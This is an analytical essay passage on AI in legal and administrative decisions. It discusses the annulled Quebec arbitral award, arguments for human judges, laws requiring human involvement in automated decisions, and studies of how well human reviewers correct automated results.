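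Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that the arbitrator gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check. If so, he consulted the program after he had made up his mind, as the judge in Cartagena did. The Colombian decision stood because real law supported it and the judge had disclosed what he asked, whereas nothing supported the Quebec award once the false citations were removed. Fake citations prove that an arbitrator failed to check his sources, but they do not prove that a program decided the case, so the inference of delegation goes a little further than the evidence.

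Justice Sheehan also stopped short of a pure rule of personal performance. He said that minor use of AI might not matter, and that a court should consider how far the breach affected the result. Here the arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had looked for real cases. (He might also have found some that supported him, because the judge noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had accepted contractual notice periods of this kind.)

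### What the new court rules allow

Courts' own rules are usually firmer. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines of September 2024, which Justice Sheehan quoted, require personal performance in its strict form by forbidding judges to delegate their decisions to an assistant or a computer program "regardless of their capabilities". In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred its district judges from using AI to reach any finding or judgment. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, which the judiciary updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It lets them use AI to summarise documents but advises against using it for legal analysis.

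American courts have been more permissive. Since September 2025, a California rule has required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on confidentiality, bias and checking for errors. Interim guidance issued to the federal courts in July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions. In October 2025, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained errors. The judges had already withdrawn the orders.

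Judges are much stricter with lawyers. In February 2026, a federal court in Kansas sanctioned all five lawyers named on two briefs that contained AI errors and called their duty to check "nondelegable". In March, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit said that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing. Mayer Brown, which reports both rulings, notes that the courts objected to the lack of checking, not to AI itself. The duty resembles a duty of personal performance, but it applies only to reading the sources, and the lawyer may leave the drafting to another person or an AI system.

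Arbitration depends on consent, so the parties can in principle choose a different kind of decider. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator if the parties agree to it, and a human reviews each decision. The association expects it to cut the length of a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. French law limits the parties' choice by allowing only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

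### The case for a human decision

Sales argues that a judge should decide personally even if a program is more capable, because fairness consists partly of human responses such as empathy and open-mindedness. At an oral hearing, the decision-maker can acknowledge what the person has been through. Sales also wants people to act as "safety valves" in areas such as welfare and social housing, where strict rules can produce harsh results. The safety-valve argument is about results, so a better system could answer it. The empathy argument does not depend on results, but it supports a right to a human *hearing* more than a right to a human decision, because an official who reads a file and never meets the claimant shows her no empathy that she could notice. Empathy also tends to be uneven, because people empathise more easily with those who resemble them.

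Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows she could one day be on trial herself, but a machine never could be, so this objection to machine judgement holds even if the machine reaches better verdicts. The argument fits juries well but is weaker for a visa officer, who will never need a visa to enter her own country, though some other official has presumably made decisions about her.

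John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) that debates about AI judges concentrate too much on whether the results are correct. He stresses the process, including whether someone is answerable for the decision. Software cannot take responsibility for sending a man to prison, as a judge can. Human answerability has limits, since judges are immune from claims for damages and jurors give no reasons, but a judge still signs her name, faces reversal on appeal and has to live with what she did. Tasioulas concludes that something valuable would be lost by replacing a judge with AI, even if the AI's decisions were accurate, but he does not conclude that doing so could never be proper.

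### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, rejects a general right to have a human decide in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers whether accuracy, participation, reasoned and individual treatment, or the effects on other people could justify such a right, and finds that none justifies it in general. Human decisions are often opaque too. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". People could enforce this right in court, and it would also address due process, privacy and discrimination.

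In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if the predicted risks match what happens: of the people given a 30 per cent risk of reoffending, about 30 per cent reoffend. Calibration alone gives a defendant little protection. If 300 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, a program that gives all 1,000 a risk of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated, yet it uses no information about any of them. Huq's right demands more than calibration in this narrow sense, but a defendant would have difficulty relying on it, because he cannot tell from his own score whether the system is a good one. He would need data about hundreds of other people, and Loomis could not even obtain the weights.

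### A system that listens and errs less

The two positions are easiest to compare if the system performs as well as anyone could ask. Suppose a tribunal hears 10,000 disability benefit appeals a year, and its judges get 9 per cent of them wrong. A new system reads everything the claimant sends, asks her about missing information, shows her the evidence against her before it decides, and answers each of her arguments. Tests confirm that the reasons it gives are the ones that determine its decisions, and it gets 4 per cent of appeals wrong.

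The judges made 900 mistakes a year and the system makes 400, so requiring a human decision in every appeal would mean 500 more mistakes a year. The concern with evidence in *Morgan* and most of Lord Mustill's reasoning in *Doody* favour the system. Some claimants would still want a person to listen to them. That wish deserves respect, but it is hard to see why other claimants should go without money to satisfy it.

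The tribunal could let each claimant choose. If 2,000 chose a judge, there would be 180 mistakes in their appeals and 320 in the rest, or 500 altogether. The extra 100 would all occur in the appeals of people who had accepted the risk. This works because the other side is the state. In a dispute between two private parties, one side's preference for a judge would expose the other to more mistakes, so both should have to agree.

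Someone must still answer for the system's mistakes, even if it makes fewer than the judges did. The judges' 900 mistakes probably had many causes, whereas the system's 400 might share one, such as a flaw in how it assesses illnesses that come and go. Somebody has to look for that pattern, explain it to the claimants and correct it. The right Huq defends depends on such a person as much as Tasioulas's argument does, although that person would answer for the system as a whole and would not need to decide each appeal.

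Delegating criminal sentencing is harder to justify, even with the same error rates. A sentence condemns the offender as well as setting a prison term, and it is doubtful whether something that cannot do wrong or be punished can condemn anyone. The arguments about role reversal and answerability reinforce each other here, and a lower error rate does not answer them. A defendant could reasonably insist on a human judge while knowing that the judge is more likely to get the sentence wrong. But he would serve any extra years that resulted, which is a good reason to let him waive the right to a human judge, as many American defendants can already waive a jury.

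## What laws requiring human involvement demand

Several American states reserve refusals of health care for clinicians, and France reserves arbitration for natural persons. Broader laws on automated decisions rarely go so far. They require a person to take part at some stage, which may mean approving each decision before it takes effect, reviewing a decision afterwards if the person affected asks, or supervising the whole system without looking at most individual cases. The main laws and proposals combine these forms of involvement in different ways:

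| Law | Status in December 2026 | When a person must act | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with a rewrite under negotiation | Before the decision, or on request if an exception applies | Regulators, and the person affected |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | On request, but usually before the decision if it uses sensitive data | The regulator, and the person affected |
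| California's regulations | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Before the decision for people who opt out, or on appeal | The state's privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | On request, after an unfavourable decision | The attorney general only |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 for benefits, credit and hiring | While the system is in use | Regulators |
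| Australia's Safeguards and Transparency Bill | Not law | Oversight of high-risk decisions, and review on request | Nobody yet |

### Approval before the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits companies and public bodies from making a significant decision about someone solely by automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. These exceptions are narrower for health records and other sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the article to SCHUFA's credit scores.

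An organisation can stay outside Article 22 by having a person take part in each decision, but guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2017 says that token involvement does not count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had blocked several drivers from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

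Article 22 comes closer than the other laws to requiring personal performance, because a decision that breaks the ban is unlawful even if the software's result was correct. But the article lets any suitable person take part, so a decision could satisfy Article 22 and still be invalid because the wrong official made it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if its staff could make the decision instead. Under the Commission's text, the exception could apply even when staff could decide. Every loan needs a decision of some kind, so the necessity test would have little effect in consumer lending. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22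 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The change may not become law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left it out. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The present Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree on a text.

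Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but has loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and the ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. The council's decision about Ms Pike's hours is one of these, because it was based partly on her multiple sclerosis. Without her explicit consent, a program could make that decision alone only if the law required or authorised it and there were reasons of substantial public interest.

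The council would reply that it needs no exception, because an officer approved the figure. Under Article 22A, whether it needs one depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act does not define. The UK data protection regulator's guidance, written before the Act, says that reviewers must weigh up the software's recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. The officer's click would not meet that standard. However, Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could determine whether the officer's involvement counts as meaningful, whatever the officer had done, much as section 103 of the Finance Act made HMRC's computer-issued notices valid.

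California also lets a business avoid its rules on automated decision-making by involving a person in each decision. The rules cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. They apply only to businesses with annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, or with large amounts of personal data. Under the test for human involvement described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision on that basis.

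An employer whose recruiter does all this for every applicant owes them nothing under these rules. That seems fair if the recruiter really does it, but applicants will find it hard to check, because the employer does not have to tell them about the software.

### Review on request

British law now lets an organisation automate most decisions that do not use sensitive data and provide human intervention afterwards, only if the person affected asks for it. The organisation must tell her about the decision and let her make representations and contest the result. A lender can therefore usually refuse credit without anyone having looked at the application.

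In California, a business that leaves decisions to software must either let people opt out beforehand or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the result. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business need do neither when the software only assesses someone's ability to do a job or a course, provided that it works and does not discriminate unlawfully. An applicant rejected by such software has no right to a human decision and cannot sue for damages under these rules. The rules therefore guarantee her neither personal performance nor retained responsibility, although discrimination law still applies.

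Colorado's law is harder to avoid. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced a 2024 act that never took effect, imposes duties whenever software "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person makes it. If a Colorado landlord relied on a low score to turn a tenant down, as happened to Mary Louis in Massachusetts, the tenant could ask for a review by someone with authority to override the result.

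The landlord must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's draft rules would narrow this exception by presuming review is required when a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The law firm Seyfarth adds that, where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the software's help.

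The rules were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. But the Chamber put human review among the duties that should come first if they were phased in. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

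The law also covers less than its list of subjects suggests. The list includes insurance and health care, but the law exempts most of the organisations that make decisions about them: insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms, and hospitals and health plans subject to federal health-privacy law. The law still covers these organisations' decisions as employers. Public benefits are also on the list, but the duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", which a state benefits office may not be.

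Review on request does not amount to personal performance. In *Barnard*, the London dock board's later approval could not validate suspensions that its port manager had no power to impose. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who merely agreed with a program could not validate a decision that the program had no power to make. A fresh decision by the right person would be valid, but only people who ask get one. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people and a fifth of them ask for a review. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, 80 people remain wrongly refused. The share who ask may be lower than a fifth, since very few of the patients in the UnitedHealth case appealed.

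Colorado's law does more to make companies retain responsibility. Using software is no defence to liability a company would otherwise have. A developer normally cannot use its contract to make a landlord cover the developer's own liability for discrimination. But when both are at fault for discrimination, the law divides the fault between them. If the developer bears 60 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss, the landlord may have to pay only $40,000, unless existing law makes each of them liable for the whole. Under *Woodland*, by contrast, Essex owed the injured girl full damages and had to recover what it could from its contractors.

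The tenant also cannot sue the landlord for refusing her a review. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty to provide one, and must usually give the landlord 60 days to correct the violation first.

### Supervision of the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many that help to decide about benefits, credit, jobs and asylum. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

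Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to check individual results in only one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as by recognizing a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. In other situations, an overseer could comply by monitoring error rates and intervening when they rise.

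These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new date for decisions about benefits, credit and jobs is 2 December 2027.

Supervision of this kind supports retained responsibility but does not create it. An agency that monitors its system can find a flaw that has caused hundreds of wrong refusals. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would probably miss that flaw. Regulators will be able to fine a company that neglects oversight up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the people whom the system wrongly refused must seek compensation under other laws.

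Colorado has moved away from supervision. Goodwin notes that the new law dropped the 2024 act's requirement to assess a system's impact. Companies will have to reconsider individual refusals, but the law imposes no general duty to find out whether the software is causing the same mistake elsewhere.

Australia's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill would require government agencies to be open about where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and a power to override in high-risk cases, and give people a fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). This would address the main complaint about the aged-care tool. But an override power alone would not ensure personal performance, because an official can hold it without ever opening a file. The proposal is also a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass without the government's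 support.

### Lord Sales's conditions

Sales suggested that an official with a discretionary power could lawfully use an automated system if she could show that her oversight was meaningful and not a token gesture, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she had considered all the relevant data. These conditions closely follow the European regulators' 2017 guidance, but the guidance helps to decide whether Article 22 applies, whereas Sales was discussing whether a public body has used its power lawfully.

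Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" matches Sales's conditions best. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its result. But Sales was describing the person who makes the decision, and Colorado's reviewer becomes involved only after someone has been refused and has requested a review.

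California's test is shorter but covers most of the same points, and a business that relies on it must meet it before the decision. The British statute relies almost entirely on the word "meaningful" and on guidance. The AI Act sets strong requirements for authority and competence, but Article 14 does not require anyone to read the claimant's evidence. None of these laws sets a minimum review time, although nobody could consider primary evidence as quickly as Cigna's doctors allegedly refused claims.

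Sales also wants courts to ask whether the official considered if the system's inputs were relevant to the decision, how accurate it had been in live use, how much weight to give to matters outside the algorithm, and how uncertain the link was between the inputs and the prediction. Few front-line officers could answer those questions. Ms Pike's officer may have sensed that 18 hours was low, but would probably not have known how often the system underestimated the needs of people with multiple sclerosis. If courts adopted Sales's list, councils would have to measure that and tell their officers. An officer could then approve individual cases properly only if somebody was also supervising the system.

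### What the person is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without working out what that person should do. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old way of dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who worries that software cannot handle unusual cases adds a human who can, and expects the pair to have the strengths of both. But a person working with software can fail in ways that neither would alone.

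Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that the person might have:

- correcting errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation
- keeping things going, or stopping them safely, when the system fails
- giving reasons that justify the decision
- protecting the dignity of the person it affects
- being accountable for the result
- standing in as a sign that somebody has taken care, or that human values count
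- slowing the process down
- keeping a job for a human (the "warm body" role)
- helping people to deal with the system.

These roles call for different people and different working conditions. Someone correcting errors needs the evidence and enough knowledge of the system to doubt it. Someone protecting a claimant's dignity may have to meet her, which isn't necessary for checking errors. Slowing the process down conflicts with the usual reason for automating it.

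The list also helps to separate the two legal rules. Retained responsibility mostly serves to correct errors and cope with failures, so a better program could take over much of the person's work. Personal performance serves more to provide justification, dignity and accountability, which better software would not necessarily provide. A law that requires "human involvement" without choosing between these purposes is hard to evaluate. Article 22 gives people a right to express their point of view, which suggests dignity, and a right to contest the decision, which suggests correction, without ranking the two. Article 14 of the AI Act is clearer, since the oversight it requires is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

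Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. They want lawmakers to specify the role of the person involved in a decision, then regulate the technology, the people and the organisation around them as a whole, as regulators do for railways and nuclear reactors. They take no position on which decisions to automate, and they disagree among themselves about how well people and algorithms decide.

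### Who takes the blame

Making somebody accountable for a system she cannot control may simply give the organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and found that its software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023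 and received three years' probation.

Ms Pike's officer is in a similar position, though unlikely to be prosecuted. Someone who overrides the software may have to justify it to a manager, or even risk dismissal, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege, but if they accept a wrong figure, they have approved a wrong decision.

In tort, vicarious liability and non-delegable duties prevent an organisation from defending itself against an injured person's claim by blaming its reviewer. The laws on human involvement likewise penalise organisations rather than individual reviewers.

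But these tort rules protect the injured person more than the reviewer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers compensated the father and then sued the son in the company's name, and the House of Lords let them recover the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. Much of the protection that careless employees have in Britain therefore comes from this agreement.

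Human review can also protect the developer from liability, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's argument that a developer owes a duty to patients depends on the errors being hard for radiologists to detect. If the radiologist could easily have detected an error, the developer can argue more strongly that the radiologist was at fault for the harm.

The risk of unfair blame is greatest when the person affected cannot sue in tort, as with most refusals of benefits or visas. The organisation then pays no damages, and a disciplinary hearing for the reviewer may be the only consequence of a bad decision. Employers could reduce this risk by recording what evidence, time and authority they gave each reviewer. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require a company that refuses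 someone to describe the role of any human reviewer as well as that of the software. An honest description would sometimes show that the reviewer had very little to do.

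## How well human reviewers correct automated decisions

Laws that require human review rely on the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong and to leave its answer alone when it is right. Researchers have tested how well people do both and describe three common failures. *Automation bias* is a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Selective adherence* means following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, such as stereotypes. A *wrongful override* replaces a correct result with a wrong one.

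Suppose Ms Pike needed all 30 of her hours. An officer who accepted the figure of 18 because it came from the system would show automation bias. An officer who accepted low figures only for people he already suspected of exaggerating would show selective adherence. If instead she needed only 18 hours and the officer raised the figure to 30 on a hunch, that would be a wrongful override.

### Caseworkers, recruiters and lenders

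*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) found both automation bias and a reluctance to accept good advice in the same group of people. In the trial, 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer with each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions beforehand to control how often each chatbot was right.

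Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. With a poor chatbot, which was right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, the average rose to 57.1 per cent. With an excellent one, which was right at least 96 per cent of the time, it rose only to 76.3 per cent. Anyone who had copied the excellent chatbot's answers would have scored about 20 percentage points higher than the caseworkers who used it. Wrong suggestions also misled caseworkers, and cut their accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds.

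These caseworkers would therefore have been poor reviewers of a good chatbot, although its advice helped them a lot. The test was harder than real work in one respect, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination in 2023 and published its full report in 2025. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

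One group of 460 professionals chose alone. A second group of 474 had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third group of 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and gave men and Germans higher grades. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

In a study by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), professionals deciding without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the bias against men but not the bias against Italians. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women instead of men, and still discriminated against Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

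Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. This weak influence was still enough to reverse the gender bias. *BiasLab* (2026) summarises another hiring experiment, in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Because the two results differ so much, an employer cannot safely assume its own recruiters will behave like the participants in either experiment.

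### What earlier studies found

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected, and that a promise of oversight could make faulty software seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight worked before they used a system. The newer experiments support that demand because their results vary so much, though some show people using algorithms well.

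In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc described three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, 904 people were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

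In the Commission's experiment, the professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality also affected their choices, by about the same amount with AI as without it.

Many older experiments used online workers who had little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

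Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The researchers gave ten correct suggestions first to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the effect would probably be smaller with a good product in a hospital.

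A trial with real patients was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who had not. The physicians had apparently not copied the chatbot, although some may have paid little attention to it.

The broadest earlier study is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The Los Angeles trial fits this pattern, because the caseworkers fell further behind their chatbots as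 the chatbots improved.

### Social workers who knew more than the score

The best evidence that people can improve on software comes from child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some children the wrong risk score. The staff, who could also read the allegation and the family's records, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

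That study relied on an accident, but Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20, based on past records, for how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

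Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases. The social workers did not simply pick the highest scores, and their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on who was caring for the children and what had recently changed.

This is strong evidence that a score can help people decide, but weaker evidence that people improve on the score, because the law did not allow the researchers to test a group in which the algorithm decided alone. They had to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the social workers with scores did slightly better at preventing harm, but the difference was not statistically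 significant. The estimates also suggest that relying on the algorithm alone would have led the county to investigate more Hispanic and low-income families.

The social workers also had a different job from Ms Pike's officer. They received one more piece of information before making a decision, whereas the officer received a finished answer and a button marked "approve".

### When the system is better than the reviewer

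The social workers had knowledge that the algorithm lacked. A reviewer may be in a much weaker position when the software is better at the whole task. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a comparison between physicians and MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. On very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

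This comparison shows that a lawmaker cannot assume the reviewer is the better diagnostician. If a physician replaced the system's diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83 to 36 per cent. To improve on the system, she would have to correct some of the 17 per cent of cases it got wrong while introducing fewer errors than she fixed. The comparison does not show how many of the system's mistakes a doctor would catch, because nobody in it reviewed the system's answers.

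Recognising a mistake can be easier than finding the answer. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice a blood test that rules it out. The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage, since a generalist in a real hospital could refer such patients to a specialist.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that in another experiment, access to GPT-4, a much older language model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the open question was how to introduce such systems in ways that improve care.

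### Three hundred cases a day

Human review reduces mistakes only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce by overturning correct decisions. In a hypothetical benefits office, software decides 300 cases a day and gets 15 of them wrong. One reviewer checks them all. She catches 6 of the errors but also overturns 2 per cent of the 285 correct decisions, an average of 5.7 a day. Her review therefore lowers the average number of errors only from 15 a day to 14.7.

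The result changes with the share of errors she catches:

| Share of errors caught | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 20% | 3 | 5.7 | 17.7 |
| 40% | 6 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| 60% | 9 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| 80% | 12 | 5.7 | 8.7 |

The reviewer has to catch 38 per cent of the errors to correct as many decisions as she wrongly overturns. If the software improves to only 3 errors a day, she will add more errors than she removes even if she catches all 3, because she will wrongly overturn about 6 of the 297 correct decisions.

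The reviewer has 90 seconds for each case in a 7.5-hour working day. That is far longer than Cigna's doctors allegedly took, but hardly enough to read a medical report. Giving every case ten minutes would take 50 hours of work a day, which would require nearly seven reviewers. The office may have bought the software to avoid paying that many people.

She could instead spend ten minutes on each of 45 cases. If the office picked them at random, they would contain only two or three of the errors. With a good way of finding doubtful cases, it might pick 45 that included 10 of the 15 errors. If she caught 8 of those and wrongly overturned 2 per cent of the other 35 cases, 7.7 errors would remain, about half as many as when she checked everything. But nobody would look at the five errors in the other 255 cases unless the claimants complained.

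Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the 300 decisions are all refusals, the reviewer's 6 corrections give money to people who are entitled to it, while her 5.7 wrongful overrides give money to people who are not. Many people would consider that an acceptable trade-off. This is a reason to concentrate review on refusals, as the American health insurance laws do, even when review hardly changes the total number of errors.

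### What makes review effective

More time should help reviewers, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias. The effort needed to make a correction also seems to matter. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. An office that lets reviewers approve a result with one click but requires a written justification to change it is therefore likely to get too many approvals. Asking for a sentence of reasons either way would remove that difference in effort.

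Independent information probably matters more. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals saw the same few facts about each applicant that the generic model had used, so they had little to add except their own preferences. The social workers knew about the new allegation, which the algorithm did not take into account. Grimon and Mills think it may even help to keep some information out of the algorithm, so that staff know what to contribute. However, this could make the algorithm less accurate, and it would not be worthwhile if staff then ignored the information.

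By this standard, Ms Pike's officer was well placed to review the figure because the officer had visited her at home. An official who saw only the answers typed into the system would have had nothing to compare the result with. Recording their own view before they see the software's result may also help reviewers, as Mayrhofer suggests for doctors.

Explanations from the software do not reliably help reviewers correct its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The Commission's professionals saw how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, but the generic model still influenced them.

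Reviewers need practical as well as formal authority. In interviews after the experiment, some of the professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the software.

Finally, someone has to check the reviewers. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend examining overrides for bias, which would reveal wrongful overrides but not the errors that reviewers miss. In the benefits office, the reviewer overturns 11.7 decisions a day and accepts 288.3, of which 9 are wrong. An auditor who read 100 of the accepted cases as well as the overturned ones would find about three of these errors, enough to show that the reviewer was missing some. The office could also mix old cases with known errors into the reviewer's work and count how many errors the reviewer caught.

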